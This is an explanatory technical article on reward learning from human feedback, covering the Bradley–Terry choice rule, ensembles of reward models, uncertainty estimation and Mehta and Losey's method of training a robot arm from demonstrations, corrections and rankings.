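# Ensembles of Learned Reward Models and Constrained Planning over a Learned Reward

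## What does a machine learn when it learns a reward from people?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses what people do or say they prefer to learn a numerical score for how good a situation is. The program then looks for behaviour that earns a high score. Engineers use this method when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to define "clean" in terms of sensor readings, and a simple formula often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula but not the person.

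The function that produces the score is called a reward model, and it is usually a neural network. Researchers often train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same feedback. Disagreement among them shows where the feedback doesn't make clear what people want. A planner can then use constrained optimisation to search for the highest-scoring behaviour that meets fixed conditions, such as a given start and goal or a speed limit. Roboticists combine ensembles with constrained optimisation for robot arms that work next to people. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, train similar reward models, so part of the evidence comes from work on text.

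### The cup and the laptop

Suppose the owner of a robot arm wants it to carry a cup of coffee across a table to a goal, and an open laptop lies in between. The owner cannot program the arm but can teach it in three ways. They can give a demonstration by guiding the arm through the whole task, give a correction by pushing the arm as it moves to fix part of its path, or watch several attempts and rank them. Mehta and Losey (2022) used this scene in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* to test a method that learns from all three kinds of input. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) had 12 people guide a real arm holding a coffee mug, and one task required keeping it away from a laptop.

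A state is the arrangement at one moment: the positions of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table. A trajectory is the sequence of states in one attempt. The reward model gives each state s a number r(s), and the total reward of a trajectory x is the sum over its states:

R(x) = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_H)

Suppose each attempt has ten states. A detour around the laptop earns a reward of 0.3 in every state, so its total is 3. The straight route brings the cup near the goal sooner and earns 0.5 in eight states, but it earns −1.5 in each of the two states above the laptop, so its total is 4 − 3 = 1. The detour has the higher total, although most of its states have lower rewards than those on the straight route.

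The owner never states any of these numbers. Something has to connect the scores with what the owner does, and most work in this field uses the same rule. For two trajectories x and y, the predicted probability that a person prefers x is

P(x preferred to y) = exp R(x) / (exp R(x) + exp R(y))

where exp is the exponential function. With totals of 3 and 1, exp 3 is about 20.1 and exp 1 about 2.7, so the owner should choose the detour with probability 20.1/22.8, or 0.88. Equal totals give 0.5. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model, psychologists the Luce–Shepard choice rule. Christiano and colleagues liken it to the Elo ratings of chess, where the gap in points between two players gives an estimate of who will win.

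Training adjusts the reward model until the rule assigns high probability to the choices people made. For the scores above, the penalty is small if the owner picks the detour (−log 0.88, about 0.13), but about 2.13 if the owner picks the straight route, in which case the scores have to change a lot.

The prediction depends only on the difference between the totals, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 0.88. A total of 3 is therefore meaningful only in comparison with another total. The data fix the scores only up to a constant, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*.

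The same rule can cover demonstrations and corrections. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats every kind of feedback as a choice from a set of options. A person who ranks two attempts chooses between them, a person who demonstrates implicitly chooses from all the trajectories they could have shown, and a person who corrects chooses from all the pushes they could have given. Its version of the rule multiplies each reward by a number β that represents how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, the person chooses at random. For the two routes above, β = 0.5 lowers the prediction from 0.88 to 0.73. As β grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard condition that the chosen option's reward must be at least as high as that of every alternative.

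### What the rule assumes about people

The rule assumes that people choose better options more often, that they make more mistakes when two options are close, and that their mistakes have no particular direction. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that a single number must capture the preference, that preferences must not be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), and that it must not matter which person gives the judgement. Real preferences are sometimes circular, and according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), this happens when different attributes decide different comparisons. The owner of the arm might judge one pair of attempts by distance from the laptop, another by speed and a third by how much coffee spilled.

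Some departures from the plain rule are easy to allow for. Under that rule, the chance of a mistake falls toward zero as the gap in reward grows, but real raters misread or press the wrong key at a steady rate. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. With this assumption, the predicted probability that a person picks the option with the higher reward never exceeds 0.95, however large the gap.

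Other departures from the rule are harder to repair. Bobu and colleagues asked people online to choose a route around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good route on each side, 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people had two more routes on the right, similar to the one already there. The rule treats each route as a separate option, so it predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did. This matters for a robot arm because its possible trajectories form a continuum in which nearly every path has close neighbours. The problem affects demonstrations if the program treats each one as a choice among all possible paths, but not rankings of two attempts.

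People may also judge a clip by something other than its sum of rewards. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two short clips of a car. In one, the car speeds towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it. In the other, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum because only the scrape has lowered the reward so far, yet most viewers would presumably prefer the second. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge how far a clip departs from the best available decisions, and this account predicted their participants' choices better than the sum did. The two accounts are equivalent for complete cup trajectories, provided that the motion is predictable, the attempts share a start and each one runs to the end of the task. The difference could matter for corrections, which cover only a snippet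 of a trajectory.

Errors that always point the same way are the most damaging. Mehta and Losey imagine a teacher who cannot reach across the table, so every demonstration stops short of the goal. Under the choice rule, stopping short looks like a preference, and more demonstrations like these strengthen the mistake. In an example from *I Know What You Meant* (2020), the robot misjudges which trajectories a person is able to show, and the inferred reward favours a spill. *Human irrationality* (2021) simulates people with various systematic biases, including short-sightedness. Treating these people as merely noisy harmed the inferred reward more than the differences among the biases did.

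Pukdee and colleagues proved that when people do not follow the rule, training converges on the nearest set of choice probabilities that the rule can express. They checked this with simulated choices. After about 131,000 comparisons, the average error in the predicted probabilities was 0.028 when the choices followed the rule and 0.066 when they did not. More data shrank both errors, but it cannot remove the part of the second error that arises because the rule cannot express the true probabilities.

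### Hand-chosen features or a neural network

There are two common ways to build r(s). The older one starts from features, quantities that a designer thinks might matter, such as the cup's distance from the laptop, its height above the table and its tilt. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the program has to learn only the weights. In a user study in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot arm carried a cup using a reward with three features (the length of the path, the distance from the table and the orientation of the cup). The starting weights were wrong, and participants corrected them by pushing the arm. A few pushes can teach the program a lot, because each weight applies across the whole table. If the owner pushes the arm further from the laptop, the weight on that distance rises for every position of the cup.

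The other way is to have a neural network compute the reward from the raw state. Nobody has to guess in advance what the owner cares about, but the network has to learn that distance from a laptop is a meaningful quantity.

To compare the two, researchers measure regret, which is the true reward of the best possible trajectory minus that of the trajectory the robot chose. If the best route is worth 10 to the owner and the robot takes one worth 7, the regret is 3. Nobody can compute regret directly for a real owner, because the true reward is never visible. Experimenters therefore use simulated people, which are programs that give feedback according to a reward the experimenters wrote.

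Mehta and Losey ran such a test with ten simulated people, each of whom gave one demonstration and 19 corrections. They compared their neural reward with Coactive, which relies on a fixed list of features, and FERL, which can learn missing features from extra demonstrations. When every method had all the relevant features, the neural reward had no advantage. It had higher regret than FERL on the laptop task, and it did worse than both methods on a task where the cup had to stay upright. When the relevant feature was missing, the result on those two tasks reversed, even though FERL received ten extra demonstrations to learn it. On a third task, keeping the arm close to the table, the neural reward beat FERL but showed no clear difference from Coactive.

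In a second experiment, 500 simulated people each gave one demonstration and ten rankings. A feature-based method beat the neural reward when it had all three features. When one was missing, its regret rose as the rankings came in, because it attributed each answer to the two features it had. The simulated people had tidy preferences, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to real owners. Still, it is plausible that a correct list of features greatly reduces the feedback needed, and that an incomplete list leads to wrong conclusions even when the feedback is good. The neural network avoids this problem, but many different networks fit the same few inputs and can give different rewards on other inputs.

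### Searching for a plan or training a policy

A reward model can't move the arm by itself. One way to use it is planning, in which a program takes a start and a goal and searches for a single trajectory with a high total reward. This is feasible for an arm because engineers know how its joints move, so the program can evaluate a path without carrying it out. If the start or the goal changes, the program has to search again.

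The alternative is to train a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. This is usually done with reinforcement learning, in which the program tries actions and shifts towards those that earn a high predicted reward. Christiano and colleagues did this for Atari games and simulated robots, updating the reward model during training as people compared clips of one to two seconds. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) took a similar approach in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, but collected all the rankings before training began. Mehta and Losey chose planning because trial and error, though easy in a game, is slow and possibly dangerous next to a person. In their user study, their method took roughly ten minutes from the first lesson to the finished motion, while the two methods that needed reinforcement learning took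 more than 15 on average.

Language models allow a cruder kind of search called best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n answers to the same prompt and the program keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, and a larger n makes the search more extensive.

To say how far such a search has moved the output away from what the model would ordinarily write, researchers use the KL divergence. Take an output, divide its probability under the new procedure by its probability under the original model, and take the logarithm. The average of this over the new procedure's outputs is the divergence, in units called nats. It is zero when nothing has changed. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a formula for best-of-n sampling:

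KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000. The measure suits comparisons within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so equal divergence across the two methods does not mean equally hard search.

### Few judgements, many candidates

People can judge only a small part of what a machine could do. In Mehta and Losey's user study, each participant gave their method two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings. If each of an arm's seven joints could take just ten positions, the arm would have ten million possible postures, and six inputs of about fifty states each would cover only a few hundred of them. Christiano and colleagues count it as a strength of their method that people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions.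 This does save human time, but it also means that the reward model had to extrapolate to the rest.

The accuracy of the guesses depends on which behaviours people compared. Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections of paired written answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. They tested all the models on pairs from one of the four collections, treating another reward model's labels as correct. The model trained on the matching collection ordered 82% of the pairs correctly, while two models trained on safety-focused collections ordered 74% and 75% correctly. Some of that gap comes from poor coverage of the test material, and the matching collection also produced wider differences in score, which are easier to get right.

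A planner searches a vast number of trajectories for the one with the highest score, including trajectories unlike any the owner has shown, corrected or ranked. The highest-scoring trajectory may score so high only because the reward model is wrong there, so 75% accuracy on typical pairs does not show that the model is accurate on the trajectory the planner picks.

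## Why do reward models trained on the same feedback disagree, and what does that show?

A reward model's score doesn't indicate how well the feedback supports it, but comparing it with the score from a second model trained on the same feedback can. The two models should make similar predictions where the feedback determines which trajectory is better, but they can differ where it doesn't.

### Three rewards that fit the same demonstrations

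Suppose the reward for carrying the cup has two features. The first is 1 if the cup stays low and 0 otherwise. The second is 1 if the cup goes around the laptop and 0 if it passes over it. A trajectory's reward is the weighted sum of the two. In every demonstration, the owner keeps the cup low and takes it around the laptop, and the program compares each demonstration with an alternative that does neither.

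Three different pairs of weights can lead to the same prediction. With (4, 0) only height matters, with (0, 4) only the laptop matters, and with (2, 2) both matter equally. Each pair gives the demonstration a total of 4 and the alternative a total of 0, so the predicted probability that the owner prefers the demonstration is always exp 4 / (exp 4 + 1), or 0.982. The robot then has to choose between a low path over the laptop and a high path around it.

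| Weights (low, around) | Probability of preferring the demonstration | Probability of preferring "low but over the laptop" to "high but around it" |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.982 | 0.982 |
| (2, 2) | 0.982 | 0.5 |
| (0, 4) | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The three rewards fit the feedback equally well but lead to completely different recommendations. This is an example of underspecification, in which the data are compatible with several models that behave differently on new cases. Here the data constrain only the sum of the two weights, so the three rewards would still fit equally well after a hundred more demonstrations of the same kind.

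A different comparison would distinguish the three rewards. If the alternative also goes around the laptop but lifts the cup high, the rewards give the demonstration probabilities of 0.982, 0.881 and 0.5, so the demonstration becomes evidence against (0, 4). Which rewards the feedback can distinguish therefore depends on the alternatives as well as the demonstrations.

### Where the differences between networks come from

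A neural network has thousands of weights or more, so many different settings of those weights can fit the same feedback. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them a few examples at a time, so the final weights depend on the starting weights and the order of the examples. Engineers can add variety by giving each network a different sample of the data. Reward models for text usually start from a pretrained language model, so ensemble members could also start from different pretrained models. Members that start from the same pretrained model can inherit the same errors.

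The standard recipe comes from Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*. They trained several networks separately, each on all the data, and averaged the predicted probabilities. Random starting weights and shuffled data were enough for good results, and resampling the data made the results worse. The usual resampling method, bagging, draws as many examples as the dataset contains but puts each one back after drawing it, so a network sees on average only about 63% of the distinct examples.

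"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" suggests five networks as a default. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the error rate fell from 22.2% with one network to 19.1% with five. Using ten networks lowered it only slightly further, to 18.7%.

Brown and colleagues varied the data by training five reward networks for simulated robots, each on different random pairs of 50-step snippets. The snippets came from the same set of ranked demonstrations, which numbered only nine in some tests, so the networks were trained on different comparisons of much the same behaviour.

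Ensemble members that start from different random weights can still nearly agree, as the cup example shows. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the error. Every demonstration has both features and every alternative has neither, so each step adds the same amount to both weights, and the difference between them never changes. If the starting weights lie between −0.1 and 0.1, that difference is at most 0.2. Every member then predicts a probability between 0.45 and 0.55 on the new choice, so the members barely disagree even though the feedback does not determine which option is better.

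Starting the ensemble members further apart would help. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty estimates for reward models by researchers at ETH Zurich, uses a related method in one ensemble, penalising each member during training for moving far from its own random starting point. This preserves differences between members that they don't need to lose to fit the data.

### Why disagreement should grow away from the data

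Training pushes all members of the ensemble towards the same predictions on the examples they share. It does not push them to agree on behaviour unlike those examples (off-distribution), where each network's output depends more on its starting weights and on the path training took. Members should therefore disagree more off-distribution.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested this by training networks on images of handwritten digits and then showing them images of letters. No digit is the right answer for a letter, so a good model should spread its probability across the digits. The ensemble's predictions on letters spread out more as the researchers added networks. This spread grew much faster than with dropout, a method that takes less compute and works by switching off random parts of a single network and comparing the results.

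The exception was the letter I, on which the networks agreed most. None of them had been trained on letters, but the letter's resemblance to a 1 could lead them all to the same error. So although high disagreement is good evidence that the data leave a question open, low disagreement is weaker evidence that the members are right.

### An ensemble resembles Bayesian inference

Bayesian statistics offers a systematic way to track every reward that fits the data. It assigns each candidate reward a prior probability, then multiplies that by the probability of the observed feedback if that candidate were correct. Rescaling the products so that they add up to 1 gives the final probabilities, called the posterior.

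Suppose we add a fourth pair of weights, (0, 0), under which the owner chooses at random, to the three pairs above, and each pair has a prior probability of 1/4. After ten demonstrations, the probability of the data is 0.982¹⁰, about 0.83, under each of the first three pairs and 0.5¹⁰, about 0.001, under the fourth. The posterior is almost exactly one third for each of the first three and about 0.04% for the fourth, so Bayesian inference has nearly eliminated the reward that fits badly and kept the three that fit equally well.

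Computing an exact average over the posterior is infeasible for a neural network. The members of an ensemble resemble a few draws from the posterior, since each is a parameter setting that fits the feedback, and averaging their predictions approximates the exact average.

*Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (Hoffmann and Elster, 2021) analyses how closely ensembles resemble Bayesian inference. If training includes a standard penalty on large weights, each network ends near a local peak of the posterior under a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The ensemble in effect approximates the whole posterior by assigning equal probability to each peak it has found and none elsewhere.

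They call this a "crude approximation". An ensemble counts every member equally, whichever region it reached in training, whereas true draws would reach each region in proportion to its probability. True draws would also spread around each peak, where slightly different weights fit the data almost as well. Ignoring that spread can understate epistemic uncertainty, the part that more feedback could remove. To correct this, Hoffmann and Elster keep the trained networks and replace each spike with a bell curve, whose width they calculate after training for the final layer. This increases the estimated uncertainty without changing the average prediction.

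Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe their ensemble method as non-Bayesian. Bayesian averaging assumes that one of the candidate models is true, and it tends to settle on a single candidate as data accumulate. An ensemble keeps combining its members no matter how much data there is, which the researchers expect to work better when none of the candidates is true. This is often the case in reward learning, because people do not follow the choice rule exactly.

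### Disagreement is different from a noisy answer

On the new choice, the three rewards predict 0.982, 0.5 and 0.018, which average 0.5. Three other members might each predict 0.5 and have the same average. The first three give incompatible accounts of what the owner wants, whereas the other three all predict that the owner is equally likely to pick either path.

A standard formula, which *RewardUQ* applies to preferences, separates the two. If p is a member's predicted probability, then

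variance of the answer = variance of p across members + average of p(1 − p)

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is noise in the human's answer. Their total is 0.25 in both cases. For the three rewards that disagree, 0.155 is epistemic and 0.095 is noise. For the three that agree on 0.5, all of it is noise. Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing questions, since asking the owner about the two paths would do a lot to distinguish the first three rewards but would teach the robot almost nothing in the second case.

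Noisy answers do not by themselves cause lasting disagreement. If the owner picks the detour 70% of the time, the average training penalty is lowest when a member predicts 0.7, so all members should converge on roughly that number given enough answers. They may still disagree after only a few answers, but that disagreement is epistemic, because more answers would remove it.

The split's accuracy depends on how varied the ensemble members are. In the gradient-descent example, every member predicted about 0.5 because they had all started close together, so the formula would wrongly label nearly all of the uncertainty as noise.

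The standard choice rule treats the reward as a fixed number and puts all the randomness in the person's choice. Under this assumption, any uncertainty about the reward is epistemic. Some researchers also add random variation to the reward. *RewardUQ* shows that this pulls the predicted probabilities towards 0.5, and that with enough variation they carry no information about which option is better.

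### Scores need a common zero and a common scale

The spread of raw scores can greatly overstate how much reward models disagree. Adding a constant to every score leaves a model's predictions unchanged, so one member of the ensemble may give the detour 3 and the straight route 1 while another gives them 103 and 101. Both score the detour 2 points higher than the straight route, but a program that compared only their raw scores for the detour would find a 100-point gap and report very high uncertainty.

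One solution is to compare the models on the difference between their scores for two trajectories, or on the choices they predict, because any constant cancels out. When a program needs a score for a single trajectory, it can instead fix the zero point during training. *RewardUQ* adds a penalty proportional to the square of the sum of the two scores in each comparison. Scores of 103 and 101 give a square of 204², or 41,616, while scores of 1 and −1 give zero and keep the same difference of 2. The paper calls this step crucial and often overlooked.

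Scale causes a separate problem. Two members can rank every trajectory in the same order while one spreads its scores ten times as widely. In a plain average, a member with a much wider spread dominates a narrower one whenever they disagree. Under the choice rule, larger gaps between scores mean more confident predictions, but limited feedback may not determine the scale. If the owner always chose the same kind of path, multiplying all the scores by ten would improve the fit, and the final scale would depend on when training stopped.

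Brown and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each network's output by its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary, before averaging. The drawback is that a network whose scores barely differ between the options gets as much influence as one whose scores differ clearly. Mehta and Losey instead limited the score of each state to between −1 and +1, which caps the differences in zero and scale but doesn't remove them.

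### How much do real reward models vary?

Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, measured the variation among reward models for text. They trained one model on about 50,000 comparisons of written answers. They then froze the underlying language model and trained ten reward heads on top of it, each a small final layer that turns the language model's internal representation of an answer into a score. All ten had similar accuracy on RewardBench, a public test of whether reward models prefer the better of two answers.

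The ten heads' scores for individual answers still varied widely. On the preferred answers in each of four test sets, the average variance across the heads was above 4, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. Under the choice rule, a 2-point gap between two answers means that the higher-scoring one is preferred with probability 0.88. In one example, the heads gave very different scores to a correct answer to the question of who created Superman.

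Part of this variation could arise because the zero point of each head's scores is arbitrary. Banerjee and Gopalan therefore also looked at the difference between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, which cancels any constant offset. These differences also varied between heads, so the heads differed by more than a constant.

The cause of the remaining variation is less clear. The heads shared one frozen language model, so fully separate models might differ more. But each head was a simple weighted sum, and the objective for fitting it to comparisons has no separate local peaks, so heads trained for long enough on the same data would probably have ended up close together. These heads had only half a pass through the data, so some of the spread may reflect unfinished training rather than anything the feedback left undetermined. For models this simple, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues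 recommend resampling the data, because random starting weights are a poor source of variety.

### Ensembles compared with other estimates

An ensemble is one of several ways to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. *RewardUQ* compared four of them on text.

| Method | What produces the spread |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 sets of small additions to the layers of the language model, trained separately |
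| Dropout | 20 random patterns for switching off parts of one trained model |
| Bayesian linear head | An approximate posterior over the weights of one final layer |

The researchers trained each method on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench. Some runs started from general-purpose language models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. Others started from reward models with up to 8 billion weights that had already been trained on about 26 million comparisons.

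Each method gave every answer a score and a range around it. A prediction counted as confident if the ranges of the two answers did not overlap. The researchers then combined accuracy and confidence in a single ranking score that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones:

ranking score = CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T)

Here T and F are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and CT and CF are how many of each were confident. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, 60 of them confidently, and gets 20 wrong, 5 of them confidently. Its score is 60/84 − 5/36, or about 0.58.

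The Bayesian linear head had the highest score in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beat it on the smallest dataset. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Both methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained as a reward model. With a general-purpose starting model, they did worse than the adapters and dropout, which can adjust the language model. Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

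They also measured calibration, which is how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, people choose the first answer in about 80% of the cases where it predicts 0.8. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was typically below 0.10 for all four methods, so ensembles had no clear advantage in calibration.

The ranges also had low error, typically below 0.04, although the error of the ensemble of heads rose sharply with the largest general-purpose model. But this measure counts an error only when the actual frequency falls outside the predicted range, so a model that always gave a range from 0 to 1 would score perfectly. The ranking score is more informative because ranges that wide would never produce a confident prediction.

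These results give little reason to prefer an ensemble to the alternatives on predictive quality alone, at least for text. They also cover only fixed pairs of answers. The researchers deliberately did not study what happens when a program optimises against the score, which is when a planner would use the estimates.

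## How is an ensemble trained from demonstrations, corrections and rankings?

The choice rule needs two trajectories, one of which the owner preferred. A ranking provides both, but a demonstration provides only the preferred one. Mehta and Losey therefore have the program generate the alternatives. They assume that the owner could have moved the arm slightly differently and chose not to, so a reward model should score the owner's trajectory higher than close variants of it. This turns demonstrations and corrections into comparisons, which lets the same networks learn from all three kinds of input.

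### Bending a trajectory to make alternatives

The program makes an alternative x̂ by adding a random deformation to the owner's trajectory x:

x̂ = x + Mλ

For simplicity, let x be a single coordinate, such as the cup's sideways position in each state. Then λ is a list of random pushes, one per state, which the program draws from a bell curve centred on zero. The matrix M spreads each push over the neighbouring states.

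Without M, every state would shift independently and the alternative would be a jagged copy of the same path. The networks would learn little from it, because small shifts to the left and right would largely cancel out in the total reward. A smooth bend moves a whole stretch of the path to one side, so the changes in reward add up.

Mehta and Losey build M from accelerations. The acceleration at a state is the position before it, minus twice its own position, plus the position after it. If the matrix A computes these values for the whole path, then

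M = (AᵀA)⁻¹

Multiplying by M enlarges low-acceleration deformations relative to high-acceleration ones, so random pushes bend the path into gentle curves. The path behaves like a thin ruler clamped just beyond both ends. In a path of five states, a push that moves the middle state 26 mm also moves its neighbours 20 mm each and the end states 9 mm each. In a path of fifty states, the end states would barely move.

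Each alternative therefore starts and ends close to where the owner's trajectory did. The networks learn a lot from the comparisons about the route but little about the destination, which the planner usually receives separately as a fixed condition.

### A loss for each kind of input

For each comparison, the loss is −log P, where P is the probability that the choice rule gives to the trajectory that should win. If that trajectory scores 1 point higher than the other, P is 0.731 and the loss is 0.313. If it scores 3 points higher, P is 0.953 and the loss is 0.049.

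For a demonstration, the program averages this loss over many deformations of the whole trajectory. It then adds up the averages for all demonstrations.

A correction enters two kinds of comparison. It should score higher than the segment the owner replaced, and higher than deformations of the correction itself. (The paper's pseudocode lists only the deformations, but its formula for the loss includes both.)

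For rankings, the program uses the owner's pairs unchanged. A ranking of three attempts yields three pairs. The program doesn't deform the winner, because the best of several attempts may still be bad. For example, an owner may prefer an attempt that spilled half the coffee to one that spilled all of it without approving of either.

The total loss is the sum of the three:

L = L(demonstrations) + L(corrections) + L(rankings)

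Suppose a half-trained network produces the following gaps, with one deformation for each input.

| Comparison | Score gap | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration against its deformation | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |
| Correction against the segment it replaced | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| Correction against its deformation | 0 | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Higher-ranked attempt against lower-ranked one | −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

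The total is about 2.37, and more than half of it comes from the ranking, which the network predicts in the wrong order. Training also concentrates on that mistake, because it widens each gap with strength 1 − P, which is 0.731 for the ranking and 0.047 for the demonstration.

Adding the losses corresponds to multiplying probabilities in Bayesian inference, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the owner's inputs are independent once the reward is known. Deformations are not independent, since a hundred of them can come from one demonstration, and averaging over them prevents that demonstration from counting a hundred times. In practice, the designer balances demonstrations, corrections and rankings through the number of comparisons of each kind, and Mehta and Losey gave the three kinds equal importance.

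### Three networks, retrained after every input

The ensemble has three networks, each with its own random starting weights. Each network takes the state as input, and can also take features the designer already knows are useful, such as the distance from the laptop. It has two fully connected hidden layers of leaky rectified linear units, which pass on positive values unchanged and shrink negative ones.

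A final tanh keeps each state's score between −1 and +1, so training cannot widen the gap between two trajectories' total scores without limit. With ten states per trajectory, that gap cannot exceed 20.

All three networks train on all the feedback, and the program averages their scores for each state. The average doesn't show how much the networks disagree, so the program can still choose a plan that two networks score high and one scores low. The program uses the disagreement only when it chooses which attempts to show the owner for ranking.

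Three networks make a small ensemble for detecting uncertainty, and Mehta and Losey did not test other sizes. Suppose a third of the networks that fit the feedback would give a certain plan a low score. If the members were independent draws from those networks, the probability that none of the three would give it a low score is (2/3)³, or about 30%. With ten members, it would be below 2%.

The program retrains the networks whenever the owner gives new input, and the robot then plans again. By default, demonstrations come first, then corrections, then rankings. Earlier work proved that it is best to collect what people volunteer before asking them questions.

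An experiment with 15 simulated people supports combining demonstrations, corrections and rankings. Each simulated person taught a simulated arm to carry a cup close to the table and, in a separate task, to avoid a laptop. Mehta and Losey compared seven versions of their method, each with a different combination of input types but six inputs in total. The version that used all three types had the lowest regret. It did not differ significantly from the method of Jeon and colleagues, which was given every relevant feature in advance.

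When the robot learned from only one or two of the three types of feedback, it did best with corrections alone or with corrections and demonstrations. Mehta and Losey attribute this to timing. The robot updated its reward between corrections but received all the demonstrations before its first update. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a correction contains more information than a demonstration.

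### What if the owner didn't care?

When the owner ranks two attempts or replaces a segment, they have seen both options. The program labels the comparisons that involve deformations on the owner's behalf, without the owner ever seeing the deformations, and some of those labels will be wrong.

Suppose the owner carries the cup 20 cm above the table but would have been just as happy with 15 or 25 cm. If asked to choose, they would pick each height about equally often. But the program labels 20 cm as the winner every time, so the networks learn a preference the owner doesn't have.

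This does no harm as long as the robot can stay at 20 cm, which is as good as any other height. It can do harm when the invented preference conflicts with a real one. Suppose the objects on the table have moved, and the only route that avoids the laptop is at 25 cm. If the networks subtract 0.3 points for the wrong height in each of ten states, that route loses 3 points. If passing over the laptop loses only 2 points, the robot will carry the coffee over the laptop. The ensemble would probably give no warning, because all its members learned from the same labels.

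More varied demonstrations would help. If the owner also demonstrates the task at 25 cm, some deformations of that path will pass near 20 cm and rank below it. These comparisons roughly cancel the ones that ranked 20 cm above 25 cm, so the score becomes nearly flat between the two heights. Participants in the user study gave this method only two demonstrations, which allows little such variety.

Imperfect demonstrations cause a related problem. Suppose the owner wants the cup to pass 15 cm from the laptop but guides it past at 10 cm. Any deformation that moves the cup outward by less than 10 cm brings it closer to the distance the owner wants, yet the program labels it as worse. If the deformations follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm, about 48% of the labels are wrong. With a standard deviation of 20 cm, about 19% are. The size of the deformations therefore matters, but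 Mehta and Losey report neither the size nor the number they used.

### What nearby comparisons leave open

Larger deformations have drawbacks. A path far from the demonstration may be just as good, for example if it goes around the other side of the laptop. A very bad alternative is also easy to score correctly, so its loss soon approaches zero and the networks learn nothing about fine details from it. Nearby alternatives are better for learning how much distance to keep from the laptop.

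But they provide little information about the rest of the table. The networks learn that the score should drop as the path moves away from the owner's. No comparison determines whether it keeps dropping, levels off or rises again further out. The program also never compares two deformations with each other, so their order is undetermined. Rankings can fill some of these gaps, but only for the attempts the owner sees.

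In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) likewise say that scores learned from preferences are meaningful only for ordering things like those compared in training. They also warn that a model trained on artificially perturbed behaviour can learn to recognise the perturbation instead of the failure it stands for. Mehta and Losey's networks are partly protected against this because they score one state at a time and so cannot recognise the shape of a bend, but they can still learn to give lower scores to positions that occur only in the deformed trajectories.

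### Robometer learns from a million trajectories

Mehta and Losey train their networks from scratch for every owner. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) instead trained one general-purpose reward model, Robometer, in advance. Their dataset contains over a million trajectories from 21 types of robot, along with videos of people. Robometer takes a video and a written instruction such as "put the bowl on the table". It builds on a vision-language model with about four billion weights, which had already been trained on images and text.

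For each video frame, Robometer estimates how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1, and how likely it is that the robot has finished. Given two videos, it also predicts which one shows the better attempt.

The comparisons required no new human labels. Some pair a successful attempt with a failed one at the same task. Others pair a video that matches the instruction with a video of a different task. The rest pair a normal video with one that runs partly backwards, so that the robot appears to undo its work. These rewound videos resemble Mehta and Losey's deformations, because both use a program to turn a good trajectory into a worse one. In the other two kinds of pair, the rejected video differs greatly from the preferred one, and some rejected videos show real failures.

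To test how much the comparisons helped, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well the final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts in scenes that were not in the training data. τ is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. A model trained only to predict progress reached about 0.3. Comparisons raised this to about 0.5, and adding failed attempts raised it to 0.64. Leaving out the rewound videos lowered τ to 0.48, a larger drop than leaving out either of the other two kinds of comparison.

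Robometer also departs from the choice rule by processing two videos together when it compares them, instead of giving each a total and subtracting. A version that scored the videos separately reached a τ of only 0.33. A planner needs a score for each option, which the joint comparison doesn't provide, so the reward comes from the progress estimate.

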